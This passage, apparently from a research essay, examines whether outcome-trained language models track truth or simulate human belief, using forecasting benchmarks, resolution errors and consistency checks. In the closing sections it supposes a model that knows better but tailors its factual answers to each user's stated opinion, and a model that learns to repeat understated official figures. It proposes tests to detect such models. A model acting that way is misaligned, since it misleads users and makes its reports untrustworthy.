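| Turtel and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | about 10,000 | 38.6 | 45.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: slightly lower than 45.8 |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 | 0.731 | 0.626 | Equal probabilities: 0.771 |

The first row gives Brier scores on 293 Metaculus questions. The second gives a logarithmic score that is 0 for 50% forecasts and 100 for perfect ones. The third gives Brier scores for questions with several possible outcomes. These scores add up the squared errors for all the outcomes, so they can reach 2.

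Mantic's gain of 7.2 points means that the trained model assigned about 5% more probability, as a geometric average, to the outcomes that occurred. Information about those outcomes may have leaked into training, because the training questions date from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the second-quarter 2025 tournament used for the test. Mantic says the model hadn't seen the test questions, but doesn't describe removing training questions about the same events or their consequences. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on forecasts dated after all the training ones.

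Some of the improvement comes from better calibration. In Turtel and colleagues' work, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.217 to 0.104. If the gaps were about equal across the range of probabilities, their squares fell from about 0.047 to 0.011, which would account for roughly half the 0.068 improvement in Brier score. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved its Brier score only to 0.239, so averaging out random variation can't explain the gain. Platt scaling might have achieved much of the calibration gain without training the model on outcomes, but Turtel and colleagues don't report that comparison.

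Better evidence also improves forecasts. When Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b without its research summaries and forecasting tools, the model gained only 3 points and never reached the untrained model's score with them. Ye and colleagues trained models to search for evidence as well as forecast from it. They divide a model's shortfall into an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, from misjudging the evidence it found. They swapped the evidence gathered by trained and untrained models and found that training had narrowed both gaps.

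A control experiment suggests that models learn something from the outcomes themselves. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two 14-billion-parameter models on their own forecasts, ranked by how close they came to the outcomes. They also trained control versions with randomised outcomes. For both models, the version trained on real outcomes forecast significantly better than the control and the original, so practice at producing forecasts doesn't explain the gain. But the models may have learned simple lessons, such as that dramatic events seldom happen.

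### Better forecasts can still be simulated beliefs

These gains don't show that the models went beyond human belief. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 85%, well-informed people estimate 70%, and a model assigns 50% before training. The model's expected Brier score is 0.1225 worse than the best possible. If it learns to assign 70%, the shortfall drops to 0.0225, so it can achieve 82% of the available improvement by better simulating well-informed people. Training on outcomes still rewards the move from 70% to 85%, which human ratings might penalise, but that reward is smaller and harder to detect because chance affects individual events.

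Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and hid the market price so that the model would rely on its own research. On 265 later questions, the trained model scored 0.254, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 and the market scored 0.189. The paper presents its model as beating the best general models, but the difference is tiny, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model. On 104 questions where the market price was between 30% and 70%, the trained model led Opus by more, 0.274 to 0.281, but the market did better than both, at 0.232.

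The clearest improvement was again in calibration, with the average gap falling from 0.185 to 0.128. The price showed what people believed, and hiding it worsened the models' scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times as much as training on outcomes improved them.

One published example shows that a forecast can score well even when the model has a poor grasp of events. The model was asked, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. After a filter blocked some pages, the trained model searched for Trump's 2024 campaign positions and reasoned about what he would do if elected. It gave a probability of 20%, and because the meeting didn't happen, the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04.

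None of these tests shows that outcome-based training gives a model information that crowd forecasts lack. Mantic found that its model's forecasts differed from those of other leading models, and the model received 40% of the weight in the best combination, but a model can differ from other language models without having information that people lack. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that nobody has tested whether the skill of a model trained like Chandak and colleagues' carries over to trading with real money or to tournaments against experts.

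### Does the habit carry over?

The results show that a model can learn to forecast more accurately when it is trained on how events turned out. They aren't evidence that a model trained on human ratings has learned the same thing, because those ratings can reward the opposite behaviour. They also don't show how the outcome-trained model will answer a question that only people can grade, such as whether an argument is sound or a plan is safe.

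Some evidence suggests that better calibration carries over to other subjects. Chandak and colleagues found that their model was also better calibrated on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on two sets of exam questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. But all three tests have answer keys, so the model may have learned to give an honest probability only when its answer looks checkable.

Even among forecasting questions, the skill didn't always transfer from one format to another. In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 questions with short written answers improved forecasts on that kind of question but not on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions improved only the yes-or-no forecasts. The final model also became more consistent on most logical checks but worse at one of the simplest, which is whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite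 add up to 100%. On one measure, its violations of that rule rose by 46%. We would expect a general habit of reporting the truth to depend less on the form of the question.

### A comparison that would help

Researchers could learn more by training copies of one base model in different ways. A base model has learned only to predict text, so they would first give every copy the same few examples of how to answer. The first copy would get no further training. The second would learn from people who rated its forecasts without knowing the outcomes, the third from the actual outcomes, and the fourth from randomised outcomes. The last three would train on the same questions and evidence.

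Then all four would forecast the same live questions, perhaps a thousand, since detecting a difference of 0.01 in Brier score takes at least several hundred. The raters would record their own probabilities before seeing any of the models' forecasts. If training on ratings makes a model simulate belief, the second copy should move towards the raters' average even on kinds of question where the raters are consistently wrong. On those questions, the third should move away from the raters' average and towards the actual outcomes. Recalibrating every copy on separate questions would show whether any advantage went beyond better calibration.

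To test for carry-over, the researchers could ask the copies for written advice that people can grade immediately and that events will later prove right or wrong. For example, each copy might review a plan for an experiment and say where it is most likely to fail. The useful cases would be those where raters preferred one copy's review but the experiment later showed that another's was right. If the outcome-trained copy was usually right in these cases, its training would have affected answers that it wasn't asked to give as forecasts. The researchers could then also train that copy on human ratings, as a developer might before releasing it, and see whether it kept its advantage.

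## What a resolved question does and does not certify

Even in a live test with thousands of questions, researchers score forecasts against somebody's decision about how each question came out, not against the event itself. Whoever decides usually reads later reports and applies the question's rules. The prediction market Kalshi's rules for one type of contract, *POLITICALECONOMICEVENTS*, list government agencies, the *New York Times* and the Associated Press as the sources that count. On Polymarket, a proposer reports the outcome and backs it with a deposit, and any participant can dispute it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* explains that the proposal stands if nobody disputes it within a set period, which ranges from two hours to two days. If someone does, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer.

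A model that predicts what people will come to report therefore scores as well as one that predicts the event. To see how the two differ, let Y be 1 if the event happens, as before, and let R be 1 if the resolver records that it happened. Suppose resolvers miss a real event with probability a and record a false one with probability b. Then

P(R = 1 | E) = (1 − a) × P(Y = 1 | E) + b × P(Y = 0 | E).

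If an event has a 70% chance of happening and the report is wrong 2% of the time whether or not it happens, a model that tracks truth forecasts 70% and a model that predicts the report forecasts 69.2%. Researchers score forecasts against the report, R, so the second model has the better expected Brier score, but only by 0.008², or 0.000064. It would take about 20,000 questions to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of the second model. Forecasting tests can distinguish a model that tracks truth from one that simulates what people believe now, but not from one that simulates what people will believe later.

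### A job count that changed sign

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates each month how many jobs employers added. Its first estimate for June 2025 was a gain of 147,000. The bureau cut this to 14,000 in *The Employment Situation* (2025) and then to a loss of 13,000 in *Current Employment Statistics Highlights* (2025). By March 2026 the estimate was a loss of 20,000, according to nteract's *The Jobs Report Has a Second Draft*. The answers to two simple questions about June changed along with it:

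| Estimate published | Change in jobs, June 2025 | Did employers add more than 100,000 jobs? | Did they add any? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | +147,000 | Yes | Yes |
| August 2025 | +14,000 | No | Yes |
| September 2025 | −13,000 | No | No |
| March 2026 | −20,000 | No | No |

The bureau revises its figures because some businesses reply late and because it recalculates its seasonal adjustments. Once a year it also checks them against tax records that cover nearly all employers. Revisions can also go up, as in *The Employment Situation* (2026), where the bureau raised its estimate for August 2026 from 133,000 to 186,000.

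Under Kalshi's *PAYROLLS* rules, contracts settle on the figure in the bureau's monthly report, and revisions made after the contract expires don't count. A contract on whether June's gain would exceed 100,000 would therefore have resolved "yes" in July. A forecaster who had noticed that hiring was weak and said 10% would have received a Brier score of 0.81, while one who said 80% would have received 0.04 (lower is better).

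A truth-tracker could have avoided this loss by reading the rules and forecasting the first report, since the number in that report is also a fact. But its good score would show only that it could predict what the bureau would publish. Even the latest estimate doesn't settle how many jobs employers added. The bureau considers a monthly change in this survey statistically significant only if it is about 136,000 or more, so the survey alone can't rule out a true gain of slightly over 100,000.

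### A map edit that settled a bet

In November 2025, Polymarket users could bet on whether Russia would capture a road junction in Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the 15th. According to the rule reproduced in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15*, the market would resolve "yes" if any part of the junction was red on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank.

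Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that, shortly before the market resolved, someone at the institute edited the map to show a Russian advance. Polymarket paid out on "yes", and by the next morning the advance had disappeared from the map. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the institute called the edit unauthorised and not part of its assessment. Users protested because Ukraine was still fighting for the town. The rule also excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map", so even under that rule the market arguably should have resolved "no".

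Some winners made a profit of 33,000%, so they had paid about 0.3 cents for a contract worth $1. A model that gave the capture a 0.3% chance would have been right about the battle, but because the question resolved "yes", it would have received a Brier score of 0.99, almost the worst possible. Suppose the crowd had given the capture a 3% chance. Each time such a question correctly resolves "no", the model's log score is 0.027 nats better than the crowd's. On a single false "yes", the model loses 2.3 nats relative to the crowd, as much as it gains from about 84 correct resolutions.

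A model that predicted people's later beliefs would have failed here too, because the institute soon disowned the edit. In the jobs case, the first report matched what people believed in July 2025, but those beliefs later changed. A forecaster has to predict what a particular resolver will decide at a particular time.

Voting doesn't always correct a bad resolution. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) warns that people with many UMA tokens can influence the result, and that Polymarket's format sometimes can't represent what happened. For example, the organisers of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but only one outcome in the market could resolve to true.

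### Why this usually matters little

For most questions, later reports are a reliable guide to what happened. News agencies rarely get the winner of an election or a football match wrong. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes disputes on Polymarket as rare, although an unchallenged resolution could still be wrong. Paleka and colleagues had a language model with internet access resolve questions written from news articles and found errors in fewer than 5%.

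Reports also depend on events, so a model that simulates later beliefs well needs much the same knowledge of the world as a model that tracks truth. Showing that a model has this knowledge is a substantial result.

This reply is weaker when the difference between forecasters is small. In the Vaticinus analysis, language models added an average of 0.0012 nats per question to the market price. In a test of 1,000 questions, one false resolution with a penalty of 2.3 nats changes the average by 0.0023 nats, nearly twice as much.

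The reply also fails when errors in the reports are predictable. If a government always understates its military casualties and a question resolves on its official count, the best forecast is the understated number. A model trained on many such questions would learn what governments announce, and might repeat those figures when asked how many soldiers died.

A forecasting test can catch a model that would be fooled today only if people eventually discover the deception, so it misses the most serious failures, which are those that nobody ever corrects. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond in the imagined vault with a fake. If the owner has the stone tested next month, the resolver will record a theft, and a model must predict that to score well. If nobody ever tests it, the resolver will record that the diamond is safe, and a model that says so will get a perfect score.

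### Conditional and causal questions

Question writers mostly choose events that will resolve soon and in public, because otherwise they couldn't score the forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) accepts that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on these questions, and asks how quickly the systems' skill declines on other kinds of questions. The article draws on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute.

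Conditional questions ask what will happen if something else happens, such as whether the stock market will crash if the Democrats win the next election. The institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. The institute expects to have a better measure within a few months.

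Researchers can score a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, a comparison that needs 660 resolved questions must start with about 6,600. Researchers can also never directly score a model's estimate of how much an election changes the chance of an event. A model might give a crash a 20% chance if the Democrats win and 15% if they lose, but only one of those forecasts can resolve.

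Even accurate conditional forecasts may not show what causes what. Alexander's example is that a bad economy could help the Democrats win and then continue after the election. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong on election day, and the opposition wins 80% of the time when it is weak and 40% when it is strong. Whoever wins, a weak economy has a 70% chance of being weak a year later, and a strong one has a 20% chance. Then

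P(weak later | opposition wins) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / 0.6 ≈ 53%.

If the opposition loses, the figure is about 33%. A perfect forecaster would therefore give very different answers to the two conditional questions, even though the election has no effect on the economy.

The difference disappears if the forecaster also specifies the state of the economy on election day. Alexander suggests that AI systems could do this for many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but not for a machine. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The forecaster also has to include the variables that matter, and could miss one and still score well on the conditional questions.

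The institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to measure the true effect and compare it with the forecast. The game's software also records the results, which removes the problem of unreliable reports. Alexander sees no obvious reason why the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting would differ between the game and the real world, but there is no evidence yet that it is the same.

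Causal questions would be especially useful for telling whether a model tracks truth or simulates human belief. People have strong opinions about the effects of taxes or policing, but events seldom settle their disagreements, so a model could repeat popular opinions on these subjects for years without affecting its forecasting score.

### Distant questions and new subjects

Skill at short-term forecasting may say little about skill at long-term forecasting. For example, one model might give each of various governments a 0.1% chance of collapsing in any month, while another gives each 0.5%. Both forecasts make survival almost certain over a single month, so even if the first model is exactly right, it takes about 1,250 independent one-month questions to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 in its favour. But if the monthly chances stay constant, the two models' forecasts imply a 21% and a 70% chance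 that a given government collapses within 20 years.

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, similarly argues that excellent human forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Forecasting skill can also fail to carry over to a new subject. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, whose records come largely from geopolitics, underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did. Conversely, Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, observes that some people with good records on AI capabilities made forecasts about politics and culture that mostly did not hold up.

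Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, during the year. AI has since solved one. We would expect this shared error if the AI forecasters were simulating human belief, but they could also have made it by extrapolating from the same evidence as the humans. Many of the failed forecasts also depended on how fast AI would improve, so they count as far fewer independent mistakes than their number suggests.

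### Checks that need no outcome

Even when the outcome will never be known, researchers can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election, a 60% chance of cutting fuel tax if it wins, and a 40% chance of doing both. The first two forecasts imply that the third should be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

If the model had to trade at these probabilities, a trader could make money from it whatever happened. The trader sells the model a contract for 40 cents that pays $1 if the party wins and cuts the tax. The trader then buys two contracts from the model. One costs 30 cents and pays 60 cents if the party wins. The other costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the party wins and cuts the tax, with a refund if the party loses. The table shows the trader's profit in cents.

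| Outcome | Contract on both | Contract on winning | Conditional contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party loses | +40 | −30 | 0 | +10 |
| Party wins and cuts the tax | −60 | +30 | +40 | +10 |
| Party wins and doesn't cut the tax | +40 | +30 | −60 | +10 |

Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by a guaranteed profit of this kind, using a more elaborate trading rule. They tested language models on ten rules of probability and compared the results with Brier scores on resolved questions. The table gives the correlations across models for some of the rules. A high correlation means that the less consistent models were also less accurate.

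| Rule | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is at least as high as either alone, and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule in the first row looks like a useful sign of accuracy, but Paleka and colleagues tested few models and many rules, so the best result may be partly luck. Models that do well at one task also tend to do well at others. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten rules combined. With a second measure of inconsistency, the combined figures were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.

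Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which researchers can use without waiting for the outcomes. But when they adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent with other rules. A model that always forecasts 50% passes the check on opposites but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

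*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* gives an example in which correcting an inconsistency can make a forecast less accurate. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts are inconsistent because anyone who wins by 5% also wins by 1%. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it wrong.

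The total squared error still falls in the second case, from 0.040 to 0.025. The true chances always satisfy the rules, so moving to the nearest consistent set of forecasts can't increase the total. But this adjustment can make the forecast someone cares about worse, and it doesn't show how far the whole set is from the truth.

The paper's own method uses the reasons behind the forecasts. A language model writes questions related to the original one, and GPT-5.1 searches for news and forecasts each separately. A smaller model then revises the forecasts together, using all of them and their reasons. On 1,587 ForecastBench questions, this lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138 and reduced different measures of inconsistency by 82–90%. Without the reasons, the improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The smaller model's training also used real outcomes, so the gain doesn't show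 that consistency can replace them. When an untrained language model did the revising, the forecasts became perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate.

Consistency checks can detect some models that simulate human belief. Suppose one person gives a party an 80% chance of winning and an 80% chance of cutting a tax if it wins, and so a 64% chance of doing both. Another gives 20%, 20% and 4%. Each person is consistent, but their average forecasts are 50%, 50% and 34%, which are inconsistent because 50% of 50% is 25%. A model that reported the average belief on each question would fail this check, but a model that simulated either person would pass, however wrong that person was.

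### Knowing and reporting

A model could use excellent knowledge of the world in every forecast and still not use it to answer other questions. It might give its best estimate when asked for the probability of a future event, but otherwise give answers that match what the user seems to believe. It would get the same forecasting score as a model with the same knowledge that always gave its best estimate, and outcome-based training on forecasting questions would reward the two equally.

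Researchers could look for this behaviour by asking a model about the same fact in two ways. In July 2025, for example, they could have asked for the chance that the Bureau of Labor Statistics would later cut its June estimate of 147,000 new jobs to below 100,000. In a separate conversation, a user who says hiring is booming could have asked for the model's own best estimate of how many jobs employers actually added that month. If the model put the chance of the cut at 80% but gave the user 147,000, its own forecast would imply that this figure was probably far too high. The user has to ask for the model's own estimate, because 147,000 would be a reasonable answer to a question about the official figure.

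Researchers could repeat this with many statistics, changing only what the user claims to believe, and score both the forecasts and the factual answers against the later revisions. If the forecasts stayed the same while the factual answers moved towards each user's opinion, the problem would be in the model's reporting rather than its knowledge. For a fact that nobody will check, researchers could still test whether the answers changed with the user's opinion, but answers that stayed the same could all be wrong.
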